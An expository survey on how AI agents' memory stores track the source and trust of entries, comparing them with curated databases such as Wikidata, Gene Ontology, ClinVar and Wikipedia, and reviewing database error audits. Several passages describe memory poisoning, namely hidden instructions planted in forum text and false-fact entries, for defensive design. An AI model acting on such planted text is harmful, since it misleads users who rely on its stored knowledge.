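# Tracking sources and trust in the knowledge AI agents collect from informal text

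## What an agent's knowledge store is and why the origin of its entries matters

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in steps, such as reading files, searching the web, running commands and writing text. The model chooses each step based on the previous ones. It keeps nothing from one task to the next. It works with the text in its context window, which is the limited amount it can process at once and starts almost empty in every new session. Developers therefore give agents a knowledge store, a lasting collection of text or facts that the agent writes to and reads from across tasks. A store may hold a user's preferences, summaries of old conversations, notes on how a piece of software works, or documents from elsewhere.

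Some of this material comes from informal sources, meaning text that nobody with editorial or expert responsibility reviewed before publication, such as forum posts, blogs, chat messages and openly editable pages. The agent stores this text alongside what the user typed and what the agent observed directly, often in the same format. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from and treat the entry as trusted knowledge when they read it back.

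### From a forum comment to a line of code

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, describes the working of a store with two functions. In slightly simplified form, let M be the contents of the store, x the agent's current input and g its goals. The agent's action a depends on all of these, but on M only through a retrieval function R, which picks out the entries that seem to bear on the input:

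a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

Here π is the language model in its role as decision-maker. An update function U then produces the new contents of the store from the old contents, the input, the action and its result o:

M′ = U(M, x, a, o)

The two formulas form a loop. R may return an entry a month after U saves it, and the action that follows affects what U saves next. Du notes that one bad write can therefore pollute a store for many steps.

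Suppose a developer uses a coding agent to maintain a reporting tool whose data comes from an open-source project that other people run. While looking into an unrelated error, the agent opens a forum thread and reads a comment: "I think they moved from MySQL to PostgreSQL in the spring release." MySQL and PostgreSQL are database programs whose commands are similar but not interchangeable.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four events that can cause an agent to write to its store. The agent may receive an explicit command to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, summarise a session that is ending or has outgrown the context window, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The forum comment most plausibly enters under the standing policy, and the agent saves only "The project uses PostgreSQL," dropping the "I think" and any mention of the forum.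 Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two memory products likewise rewrote a hedged remark as a flat statement in every trial. When a summary also removes the sign of an untrusted origin, researchers call this laundering.

Six weeks later, the developer asks for a script that exports last quarter's figures. The retrieval function selects a few entries, including the sentence about the database, and the agent's software places them in the context window with the request. The model writes the script for PostgreSQL. It does not reopen the thread because the entry does not identify it. If the comment was right, the stored entry has saved the agent a search. If it was wrong, the script may fail at once or, worse, connect to an abandoned copy of the data and return old figures that look plausible.

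Products differ in how they handle each step. GitHub (2026) describes a memory for its Copilot agents that stores each fact with a reason for keeping it and citations to specific lines of code. The software instructs an agent to check those lines before using the fact. That works well for claims about code the agent can see, but the forum comment is about someone else's database, and the developer's repository may contain no line that confirms or refutes it. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the service also deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, so the database entry would have been deleted before the work on the export script unless another task had used it first.

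The coding agent Claude Code relies on plain text notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the agent decides what is worth saving, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index at the start of each session, and opens other notes when it needs them. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that summarises the Codex agent's earlier threads. An optional setting excludes every thread in which the agent used web search or other external tools. That setting would keep the forum comment out of the store, along with anything true that the agent learned in the same thread.

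### Retrieval by similarity

None of the four documents on Copilot, Claude Code and Codex describes a search by similarity, but Du calls it the default way to retrieve entries from a large store. It depends on an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. One of the models that OpenAI offers produces 1,536 numbers for any text, long or short. Texts on related subjects receive vectors that lie close together. To answer a query, the store computes the query's vector, compares it with the vectors of its entries and returns the closest few. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

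cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

This kind of closeness reflects subject matter. The question "Which database does the project use?" lies near "The project uses PostgreSQL", but also near "The project uses MySQL" and "The project does not use PostgreSQL". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, gave nine embedding models the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" along with a close paraphrase and a simple negation of it. Eight models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. In a larger set of sentence pairs, the models usually placed the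 paraphrase closer when people had rated the pair nearly equivalent, but placed the negation closer about half the time when the human rating was between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. The problem is probably worse in longer texts, where a "not" is a smaller part of the whole. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two near-identical sentences about research grants had a similarity score of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated.

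Outdated entries cause similar trouble. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) filled a store with successive versions of facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for, and asked for the current value. Every version names the athlete, so all of them match the question about equally well. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two closest entries by date raised the share of questions with the current answer in first place from 46% to 92.5%. However, the model still received the outdated entry alongside the current one, and one of the two models tested answered worse with the sorting than without it.

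### Origin, trust and truth

A retrieval function that ranks entries by subject does not establish where the database entry came from, how much trust the store assigns to the channel that delivered it, or whether the project uses PostgreSQL.

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from and what happened to it on the way. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, uses a similar definition taken from IBM. For the database entry, a full record would include the thread, the commenter's account, the date and the fact that the agent wrote a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, also distinguish what influenced an action from what supports a claim. A log may prove that the export script used PostgreSQL because of the stored entry, but that gives no reason to think the script is correct.

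A trust level is a grade given to an entry based on the channel it arrived through. In the memory system Karunanidhi (2026) tested in *Utility Under Attack*, the user's messages rank as internal, while web pages, tool output and other agents' writing rank as untrusted. Karunanidhi stresses that the label does not encode truthfulness. This makes it practical, because software can assign the grade when it stores the entry, without checking whether the entry is true.

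In the database example, an entry can go from true to false while its source thread and the forum's grade stay the same. This would happen if the comment was correct but the project moved back to MySQL in the autumn.

The trust level can also change while the source stays the same, because it depends on the policy of whoever runs the store. Karunanidhi's system classes tool output as untrusted, but Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, a memory system for coding agents, give tool results the highest of three grades because they consider output such as a migration log to be direct observation of the system. If a page-fetching tool delivers the forum thread and the software logs it as a tool result, the same comment by the same person could receive the lowest trust level in one store and the highest in the other. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports an experiment that presented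 the same falsehood under three declared trust relations. The declared relation determined whether the artificial actors adopted the falsehood and acted on it.

Finally, the origin of a statement can differ while its truth and the trust placed in it stay the same. The agent might have found the same correct statement in a public chat channel, which a store would grade as low as the forum. The difference matters if somebody discovers that the forum account belonged to a spammer. The store's owner then needs to find every entry that came from that account, which is possible only if the store recorded provenance.

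Systems that use an entry's origin as a substitute for its accuracy make predictable errors. Islam and colleagues identify two in their own design: a newer, correct document cannot override an older statement by the user, and a wrong tool result can. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested the use of provenance to identify false claims. Its tracing rule marked a claim as false if it repeated a known falsehood word for word, cited a false source or rested on a declared false belief. The rule agreed with a grader that judged the sentences themselves when Qwen wrote the claims, but when Llama wrote them, it missed 1,524 false assertions and flagged 120 claims that asserted nothing false. An agent can repeat a falsehood without naming its source, or mention a false source without endorsing it.

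### Four ways an entry can mislead

The sentence about PostgreSQL could do harm for several unrelated reasons.

| Kind of entry | How it would look in the example | Hostile author? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The comment also contains text addressed to the agent, directing it to do something the developer never asked for | Yes |
| Plain false statement | Somebody who wants the reporting tool to break announces a move that never happened | Yes |
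| Honest mistake | The commenter has confused the project with another of a similar name | No |
| Outdated fact | The project did move in the spring and has since moved again | No |

Most work on the security of agents concerns hidden instructions, which a filter can learn to detect because a command addressed to a model differs in form from ordinary conversation. False-fact poisoning places plain false statements in a store so that the agent later relies on them, and these statements have no distinctive form. Karunanidhi's example is a stored exchange about a user's Spotify playlists which gives their number as 15 when it is 20. A filter would need the correct number to catch the error, and a system that had that number would not need the stored entry. Experiments show that a small share of such entries can do serious damage.

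A liar and a person who misremembers can post the same sentence. Inspecting the sentence won't show which of them wrote it, so a defence against plain falsehoods has to handle honest mistakes too. An attacker can target questions the agent is likely to face and repeat the claim in several places, while honest mistakes are scattered more or less by accident. Agents also make their own mistakes. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to another program always fails. It saves the conclusion, avoids the call from then on and never collects the evidence that would correct it.

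Outdated facts differ from the rest because nobody had made a mistake when the agent recorded them. To handle them, the store must track both valid time, the period in which a value held, and recording time, when the value was entered. Islam and colleagues give the example of a payments service's database. The user reports PostgreSQL 14 on day 1, and a migration log shows PostgreSQL 16 on day 9. LEDGER closes the old entry on day 9 but keeps it, so on day 10 it can still answer correctly about day 6. However, it does not read dates inside the text. If a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER dates the change to the day of the message, and its record is wrong for the days between. In the forum example, the gap could be months.

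Often the correction never arrives. Kwon fed two memory products conversations in which a colleague, Alice, had administrator rights that she later lost. Both products updated the entry if the loss came up in the conversation, but if it happened outside it, both kept an unqualified statement of her old rights, with nothing to show that it might be out of date.

### Why compare agents with curated knowledge bases

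People have long maintained large collections of second-hand claims, such as Wikidata, an openly editable database of structured facts; Swiss-Prot, a protein database whose entries expert curators review; and the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes and their products do. Their maintainers take most of the content from sources of uneven quality, and other databases and programs copy the claims. The maintainers have had to decide how to attach a source to a single claim, what to do when sources disagree and how to retire a claim that no longer holds. Murshed's test of outdated facts relies on Wikidata's editors having recorded the years in which each value held. Few agent stores have anything comparable. GitHub considered a separate service to resolve conflicts and expire old entries in Copilot's memory, but judged that it would add too much engineering and cost at GitHub's scale. It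 chose instead to check citations when an entry is used.

The comparison has limits. A Swiss-Prot curator reads scientific papers and can spend hours on an entry, whereas an agent may take in a forum comment in seconds. Scientific curators also seldom face sources written to deceive them, although Wikidata has to deal with vandals. If a class of error persists under expert curation, there is little reason to expect an unattended agent to avoid it. A rule that works well for curators still needs to be tested against hostile text.

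Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and some are stronger than others. The rules used at curated databases show what maintainers have found workable over many years, though a written rule may go unenforced. Audits compare a sample of entries with their sources to give an error rate for one database at one date. To learn how long errors last and how far they spread, researchers must follow entries through successive releases. The record for AI systems is shorter. Observing deployed products shows which sources they use, but seldom why. Experiments that plant known falsehoods in a test store can isolate a cause, but usually in an artificial setting. There are also proofs, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives one that models the path from writing through retrieval to action and establishes when an entry of untrusted origin can authorise a consequential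 step. The guarantee holds within the model and covers what an entry can authorise, not whether it is true. An accurately labelled entry may therefore still name the wrong database.

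## How curated knowledge bases record sources, disputes and outdated claims

Wikidata's editors can record a claim without first settling whether it is true. Under Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy, the database gives the population of Germany according to a named source, such as *The World Factbook*. Editors can enter conflicting claims from two sources and record their judgement between them in a separate field. The Gene Ontology, the protein database UniProt, the genetic archive ClinVar and Wikipedia also keep a claim separate from the grounds for it, but they variously grade the kind of evidence, the amount of review or the publisher.

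### A Wikidata statement taken apart

Most sources, including the book *La Mort de Balzac*, say that the novelist Honoré de Balzac died on the evening of 18 August 1850. The German National Library's authority file, a catalogue that helps librarians tell authors apart, gives 19 August without specifying where the date came from. Wikidata holds both dates, and *Help:Deprecation*, Wikidata's help page on deprecation, uses them as an example. The statement with the later date has these parts:

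| Part | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item and property | Honoré de Balzac, date of death | Fixes what the statement is about |
| Value | 19 August 1850 | Makes the claim |
| Qualifier | Reason for deprecated rank: incorrect value | Adds context |
| Reference | The German National Library's authority file | Identifies where the value comes from |
| Rank | Deprecated | Records how editors regard this value beside the others |

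Wikimedia's *JSON* describes a data format in which each date has a precision, so software can tell "1850" from "1 January 1850". A statement can also record that a property has no value, or that it has one that is unknown. Both differ from a blank, which may only mean that no editor has filled it in yet.

*Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) found qualifiers on only about 20% of the 1.6 billion statements in a January 2025 copy of Wikidata. Some qualifiers only add detail. Others mark the claim as uncertain or limit it, as when one of IBM's official websites is official only for Germany. Removing a qualifier that limits a claim or marks it as uncertain changes the statement's meaning, much as the memory products in Kwon's tests changed a remark by dropping its hedge. Contributors get little help in choosing the right qualifier. Of the 300 that Falquet and Aljalbout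 judged most important, only 148 had a description that mentioned their use as qualifiers.

In Wikidata, a reference, the source cited for a claim, is a structured record with its own identifier. *Assessing the Quality of Sources in Wikidata Across Languages*, by Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), gives the example of one reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary that supports both the birth date and the death date of the painter Diego Velázquez. References and statements link to each other, so an editor who doubts a reference can find the statements that rely on it. According to *Help:Sources*, Wikidata's help page on sources, a reference to a web page should include the title, the language and the date of publication or retrieval. It should also include the address and date of an archived copy, so that other people can trace the source if the original address changes.

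### How ranks decide what a query returns

A new statement in Wikidata has normal rank, which expresses no judgement. Editors may raise a statement to preferred rank if its value is the most current or best represents consensus, and lower one that they know to be wrong to deprecated rank. According to the help page *Help:Ranking*, a simple query for a property of an item returns the preferred statements if there are any, and the normal ones otherwise. It never returns deprecated statements.

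The query service does this by storing two versions of the data. One has every statement with its qualifiers, references and rank. The other has just the bare values of the statements with the best rank available. Simple queries read the second version, so a user who wants Balzac's rejected date has to query the first.

Wikimedia's example uses data from 2020 that lists two mayors of New York City, one who took office in 2014 and one who served from 2002 to 2013. Both statements are correct, but the statement for the mayor then in office has preferred rank, so a simple query returns only him. If editors had only added the next mayor at normal rank when he took office in January 2022, simple queries would have kept returning his predecessor until somebody changed the ranks.

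Editors therefore mark outdated values differently from wrong ones. The former mayor's statement keeps its normal rank and gains an end date, as do a marriage that ended in divorce and a population figure from an earlier census. Editors deprecate values that were never right, though people may once have believed them, and some that an authority has withdrawn. The neuroscientist Karl Zilles, for example, has two researcher numbers in Wikidata, one of them deprecated because the issuer withdrew it. Editors should also give a reason for deprecating a value, and the available reasons include an election whose result was invalidated, the confusion of two people, and a recorded date of death for someone who turned out to be alive.

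If a known error is deleted, the next contributor can add it again. When Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops Wikidata's software, announced the ranks, it listed typing errors in influential texts among its examples of deprecated values. People will keep finding such errors and entering them in good faith. A deprecated statement shows them that somebody has already considered the value and rejected it. It also preserves the history of an idea. For example, the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos has references and is useful to historians.

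Even a deprecated statement needs a source that the public can check. A trivia website dates Balzac's death to 17 August, but according to Wikidata's help page on deprecation, his item omits this date because editors do not consider the site reliable. Editors accepted the first of the three dates, kept the second as a marked error from a usually reliable source, and never added the third.

A reference shows where a value came from, while a rank shows the community's consensus about it. Editors are supposed to settle disagreements on the item's discussion page instead of changing ranks back and forth, and they can use the qualifier "statement disputed by" to name whoever objects. Anyone who can edit an item, including a vandal, can change its ranks.

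Wikidata editors do not always record disputed and outdated claims as the design intends. In a complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where developers and users discuss software problems, one editor describes dozens of edits in which people added values without the right rank, or deleted values that they should have deprecated or that were already deprecated. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common such edits are. In *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the visual artworks in Wikidata had a recorded debate about who made them, compared with 8.5% in the image collection of the RKD, a Dutch institute for art history. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the RKD deliberately collects rejected attributions and concentrates on Dutch art. Still, the gap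 is about twentyfold, and Di Pasquale and colleagues suggest that the several overlapping ways of entering a doubt discourage contributors.

### Which Wikidata claims need a reference

Most do. Wikidata's help page on sources allows three exceptions:

- An undisputed piece of common knowledge, such as that the Earth is a terrestrial planet
- A value that leads straight to its own confirmation, such as a book's number in a library catalogue
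- A fact for which the item is itself the source, such as the author of *The Hunger Games*

A note that a value was "imported from" Wikipedia does not count as a reference, because the Wikipedia article should have its own source, which the editor should find and cite. In Wikimedia's example data, the only reference for New York City's coordinates is an import from the English Wikipedia. That note would help someone trace a faulty batch of imports, but it gives no independent reason to believe the coordinates.

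Under Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy, which the community has not adopted, web pages by unknown authors are unwelcome as sources, but a personal blog may support a statement about its own author if the information is not self-serving. The proposal also makes whoever adds or restores a statement responsible for finding a source, and warns that unsourced statements will be removed. Amaral and colleagues describe enforcement of this guidance as patchy, and when they wrote, Wikidata's automatic quality checks did not cover references. They found that about 60% of references contained a direct web address. The rest pointed to a source in another way, such as through another Wikidata item or an identifier in an outside database.

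### Evidence codes in the Gene Ontology

In Wikidata, a laboratory experiment and a remark in a textbook both appear as references, and the reader must open them to see the difference. The Gene Ontology records the kind of evidence in a separate field. The project maintains a vocabulary of about 40,000 terms for what genes do, arranged from general to specific. Curators link these terms to gene products, which are the proteins and RNA molecules that genes encode, and each link is called an annotation. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, an annotation must have at least a gene product, a term, a reference and an evidence code, which is a label for the kind of evidence that supports the claim. Gene Ontology's *Elements of an annotation* also lists the name of the group that made the annotation and the date of its last edit.

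Suppose a team uses a fluorescent stain to locate a protein and finds it in the cell nucleus. A curator who reads the paper links the protein to the term "nucleus", cites the paper and adds the code for a direct assay. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six groups:

| Group | Example of a code | What supports the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Inferred from Direct Assay | Results in the cited paper about this gene or its product |
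| Phylogenetic | Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor | A reviewed model of how related genes gained and lost the function |
| Computational analysis | Inferred from Sequence or structural Similarity | Analysis of the sequence or other data, with varying input from a curator |
| Author statement | Traceable Author Statement | An assertion by the authors of the cited work |
| Curator statement | No biological Data available | A curator's judgement that fits none of the other groups |
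| Electronic | Inferred from Electronic Annotation | A program's output, which nobody reviewed individually |

Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, an older guide on the project's wiki, says that the codes cannot be used to measure an annotation's quality, so the table is not a ranking from best to worst. A careful experiment and a careless one get the same code, and an automatic method that experts have tuned for years may produce better annotations than a hasty reading of a paper. The codes help users choose annotations for a particular purpose. For instance, somebody testing a program that predicts gene function will want to exclude annotations that came from similar programs.

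The phylogenetic and electronic codes both mark derived entries, which people or programs make from other entries by copying, summarising or inference. A phylogenetic annotation can be traced to the particular experimental annotations behind it, so if one of those is rejected, a curator can find what depended on it. Electronic annotations generally cannot be traced to an experimental source. Most of them come from three methods: assigning terms to any protein whose sequence matches the pattern of a known family, translating UniProt's keywords into the project's terms, and copying experimental findings to the corresponding gene in a related species.

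Gene Ontology also limits the age of electronic annotations. Under a rule in its *assigned by gorule report*, they should be less than a year old, and the earlier checks described in *Annotation Rule Engine (Archived)* deleted older ones. A program can easily regenerate its output, so an expiry date loses little and clears away results from superseded data. Annotations that a curator made from a paper have no such limit, and removing them by date would mean somebody had to repeat the work by hand.

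Curators revisit those annotations when a new experiment contradicts the old one, the guidelines change, or the project revises a term. Term revisions are frequent. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that the project added 768 terms and retired 4,173 between late 2022 and July 2025. Retiring a group of terms for proteins that bind to histones, which package DNA, led curators to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. Since 2022 the project has no longer merged terms. Retired terms stay on record as obsolete, with a pointer to a suitable successor where one exists, so old datasets that use their identifiers can still be interpreted.

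The project archives its releases and asks researchers to cite the one they used. Its rules forbid annotations to retracted publications. Outsiders can report an error or a missing annotation, but the consortium's member groups make the change.

### Recording that a gene does not do something

A missing annotation does not show that a protein lacks a function, because nobody may have looked for it. The Gene Ontology therefore has two further kinds of entry. If curators have looked and found no demonstrated role, they link the gene to the most general term and add the code for "no data". If there is evidence that the gene product lacks a function people would expect it to have, they add the modifier NOT.

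Positive and negative annotations spread through the vocabulary in opposite directions. Write A ⊂ B if term A is a more specific kind of B, as "protein serine/threonine kinase activity" is of "protein kinase activity". Then, for a gene product x:

x has A and A ⊂ B, therefore x has B

x does NOT have B and A ⊂ B, therefore x does NOT have A

The second line follows logically from the first. It also makes a NOT on a general term a very strong claim, because the NOT rules out every more specific function too. Gene Ontology gives a cautionary example from *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects people. An experiment showed that losing a certain sugar-phosphate from the cell wall did not affect whether immune cells recognised the yeast. From this, a curator had annotated the gene MNN4 as NOT involved in interactions between species. That ruled out a role for the gene in any such interaction,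 which the experiment could not establish.

For the same reason, NOT requires an experiment showing that the protein lacks the function, or sequence data showing, for example, that it has lost a part essential to that function. Curators may not use NOT for an experiment that merely failed to find an effect. They also should not use it for every place in the cell where a protein was absent, or for conditions under which it was inactive. When published experiments conflict and nobody has resolved the conflict, curators can keep both the positive and the NOT annotation, each with its own reference.

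Curators seldom use the modifier. INCATools' *GO Annotation Analysis*, a demonstration of software for working with such vocabularies, reports it in 28 of the 120,916 yeast annotations in the January 2020 release. A program that reads only the gene, the term and the reference will interpret those 28 as the opposite of what they mean, and the errors will be too few to show up in overall statistics.

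### Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

UniProt divides its protein database into two tiers, the unreviewed TrEMBL and the reviewed Swiss-Prot. Programs create TrEMBL entries, mostly by translating DNA sequences that researchers have deposited in public archives, and other programs then add predicted names and functions. To review an entry, a curator reads the literature, compares related sequences and corrects the automatic annotation. The entry then moves to Swiss-Prot under the same accession number. Swiss-Prot has a little over half a million entries, and TrEMBL is over a hundred times larger.

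The label "reviewed" applies to the whole entry, even if some lines in it don't rest on an experiment. In a Swiss-Prot entry, the protein's function may come from a cited paper while the position of its active site is inferred from a similar protein. UniProt therefore also attaches evidence to individual annotations, using the same vocabulary of evidence types as the Gene Ontology. Curators can also add a caution in prose, for instance when papers disagree about what a protein does.

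UniProt reruns its annotation rules at each release, so a change to one rule can fix or introduce errors in thousands of TrEMBL entries. A Swiss-Prot entry changes when a curator revisits it. UniProt keeps earlier versions of entries in both tiers available. If curators find that two entries describe the same protein, they merge them and keep the old accession number as a secondary one that leads to the combined entry.

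### ClinVar's stars and conflicting laboratories

Laboratories that test patients' DNA have to judge whether a variant, a difference from the reference sequence, causes disease. Two laboratories may disagree about the same variant. ClinVar, run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, collects their judgements without making its own.

Each ClinVar submission belongs to the organisation that sent it. It lists the variant, the condition, a classification and usually the date the submitter last evaluated the evidence. The standard scale for inherited disorders has five steps: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. ClinVar's software combines the submissions for a variant into a summary and gives the summary a review status, which it displays as stars.

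| Stars | Review status |
|---|---|
| 4 | A practice guideline covers the variant |
| 3 | A recognised expert panel has reviewed it |
| 2 | Two or more submitters supplied their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One submitter supplied criteria, or several did and they conflict |
| 0 | Nobody supplied criteria, or nobody gave a classification |

Suppose three laboratories submit a variant to ClinVar as pathogenic and two as of uncertain significance, all with stated criteria. ClinVar summarizes the variant as "conflicting classifications of pathogenicity", with a count for each class and one star, rather than adopting the majority classification. If the laboratories had disagreed only over whether the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, ClinVar would have shown the two classes together without reporting a conflict. If an expert panel later classifies the variant, its classification becomes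 the summary, with three stars, and the five original submissions stay on the page beneath it.

The second star reflects agreement, which is weaker than corroboration, or support from sources that did not copy the claim from one another. Two laboratories can agree because both relied on the same paper. The stars do not show whether this happened, so a reader has to compare the evidence in the submissions, some of which contain little evidence.

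Submissions to ClinVar do not expire, and its staff do not rewrite them. A classification from ten years ago counts towards the summary until the laboratory updates or withdraws it, so a single laboratory that has stopped updating its submissions can keep a variant in the conflicting category for years. Curators at ClinGen, a programme that evaluates the clinical importance of genes and variants, can partly remedy this by flagging submissions that look outdated or poorly supported. A flagged submission remains visible but no longer affects the summary.

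### Wikipedia's rules for sources

Wikipedia records claims as prose with footnotes rather than in separate data fields. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check the content against published, reliable sources. According to its page on citing sources, editors should cite a source in particular for material that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, and such material may be removed if nobody finds one. An uncontroversial sentence does not need a footnote. A footnote may cover the clause, the sentence or the whole paragraph before it, and software cannot reliably tell which.

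Wikipedia also has no equivalent of a deprecated rank for statements. Readers see the same page that editors work on, so editors usually remove a value they know is wrong, though the page history preserves it. When reliable sources disagree, the article should describe the disagreement and give each view space in proportion to its support in those sources.

Editors put most of their grading effort into publishers. They argued about the same newspapers and websites so often that they started a list of "perennial sources", which summarises past discussions and grades each source. The main grades are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. "Deprecated" has a harsher meaning here than in Wikidata. Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source at all, and the software may warn them if they try. They deprecated the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* in 2017.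 Some sites also go on a blacklist, which blocks links to them.

One publisher can have more than one grade. The list rates articles by the staff of the business magazine *Forbes* as generally reliable but those by its outside contributors as generally unreliable, because the contributors publish with little editorial oversight. A single trust level for the whole web domain would hide this difference. The grades are only a starting point, since a reliable newspaper may be a poor source for a medical claim. A new community discussion can change a grade, and an administrator or other experienced editor usually sums up the outcome.

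Wikipedia generally does not accept user-generated content as a source, including forum posts, open wikis, most of the film database IMDb and Wikipedia itself. Self-published work, such as a personal blog, is also generally unacceptable, with two exceptions. An established expert's blog may support a claim in the expert's field if reliable independent publishers have already published that person's work on the subject. Self-published work may also support claims about its own author if the claims are not unduly self-serving and nobody has reason to doubt who wrote it. Editors may never use a self-published source for claims about another living person, even if its author is an expert. Both exceptions require the editor to establish who the author is, which is seldom possible for a pseudonymous comment.

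When a journal retracts a paper, a program called RetractionBot looks for Wikipedia articles that cite it and adds a warning beside the citation. It leaves the claim itself unchanged, so an editor has to decide whether to remove the claim, find another source for it, or keep the citation because the article discusses the retracted work.

### Where the four approaches differ

| | Wikidata | Gene Ontology and UniProt | ClinVar | Wikipedia |
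|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that carries the source | One statement | One annotation | One organisation's submission about a variant | A passage of prose |
| What the grade describes | The standing of a value among its rivals | The kind of evidence, and in UniProt whether a curator reviewed the entry | The amount of review and agreement | The general reliability of a publisher |
| Conflict | Rival values stand side by side, with ranks | Positive and NOT annotations can coexist; UniProt adds cautions | The summary reports the conflict until submitters agree or an expert panel decides | The text describes the disagreement |
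| Age | End dates for outdated values | Programs rerun their annotations; curators review theirs when something changes | A date of last evaluation, with no expiry | Editors revise the text when they notice |
| Who may change a grade | Anyone who can edit the item | Member groups and UniProt's curators | Software recalculates it from the submissions | The community, by discussion |

The grades are not interchangeable. A Wikidata value can have preferred rank with only a weak source if nobody has offered a better one. An annotation with an experimental code may come from an experiment that nobody has repeated, and a newspaper rated generally reliable still prints errors. If a system combined the grades into one trust score, it would lose the reason for each grade, and there would be no way to tell which grades a new discovery should change.

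When a paper is retracted, knowledge bases differ in who must act on the claims that cite it. In the Gene Ontology, an automatic rule bars annotations based on the paper. On Wikipedia, a program alerts editors, who decide what to do. Wikidata's rules on ranks include no automatic response to retractions, so a statement based on the paper keeps its rank until an editor notices. In ClinVar, the laboratory that cited the paper has to reconsider its classification, and other users can do little except ask it to or submit a conflicting classification.

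## How often curated entries are wrong: audits and error estimates

Published error rates for curated databases range from under 2% to nearly 50%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error. Many checked only whether an entry's cited source contained the claim. An entry that passes this check can still be false if the source is wrong.

### Two genome databases checked by outsiders

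EcoCyc describes the genes of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and the Candida Genome Database does the same for *Candida* yeasts. Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014), in *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, recruited eight scientists and PhD students as validators to check the two databases. None worked for the database they were checking, though several were curators at the other one. A web service picked a gene at random, and the validator chose up to five facts on its page, such as that an enzyme needs a certain cofactor, that cited a paper. The validator then read the paper and counted the fact as an error if it was not there.

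| | EcoCyc | Candida Genome Database | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts checked | 358 | 275 | 633 |
| Errors on the first count | 8 (2.2%) | 13 (4.7%) | 21 (3.3%) |
| Errors after review | 5 (1.40%) | 5 (1.82%) | 10 (1.58%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.28–2.79% | 0.36–3.64% | |

The first error count was about twice as high, partly because validators had missed facts that were in the cited papers in a few cases. In four other cases, the cited paper did not contain the fact, but another publication, often one cited on the same page, confirmed it. Keseler and colleagues did not count these as errors because a wrong citation would not lead a user to a false scientific conclusion. That is reasonable for users who only want the fact, but less so for those who rely on provenance, because a search for entries based on a retracted paper will miss any that cite a different paper by mistake.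 Counting the four cases would raise the overall error rate to 2.2%.

For some of the ten remaining errors, curators had apparently attached descriptions of mutants to the wrong gene. In another, a curator credited a single protein with an activity of the whole complex it belongs to, and added an evidence code for an experiment that the paper did not report. Another curator overlooked a figure and relied on the text's confusingly worded summary of it.

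Facts from one gene page are not independent, because one misread paper can make several of them wrong. To allow for this, Keseler and colleagues drew 10,000 artificial samples by picking whole genes at random from those checked, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the resulting error rates. For each database the upper limit is about ten times the lower one, so the difference between the two databases is weak evidence that one is more accurate. Validators could choose which facts to check, which may also have affected the result. Somebody unfamiliar with the Gene Ontology, for instance, might avoid its annotations or fail to recognise a wrong one.

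Users seldom report errors. EcoCyc received about one report every two months, and the Candida database one or two a year. At the measured error rate, 10,000 EcoCyc facts would contain about 140 errors, which users would need more than 20 years to report at one every two months. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *BindingDB in 2024*, about a database of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins, treats fewer than ten reports a year as encouraging. The most common error in that database is confusing nanomolar with micromolar, which makes a value wrong by a factor of 1,000.

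### Why estimates for protein interactions differed tenfold

Several databases record which proteins bind to each other, and early audits of them had alarming results. In *Literature-curated protein interaction datasets*, Cusick, Yu and colleagues (2009) reread the papers behind four samples of entries.

| Sample | Interactions checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast, one supporting paper | 100 | 35% |
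| Human, one supporting paper | 160 | 45% |
| Human, two or more papers and databases | 188 | 8.5% |
| The plant *Arabidopsis*, two papers or two databases | 100 | 6% |

Cusick and colleagues attributed the errors more to the papers than to the curators. Authors often fail to say which species a protein came from, and genes share names. In one case, two yeast genes were both called SWC3, and the database had listed an interaction under the wrong one.

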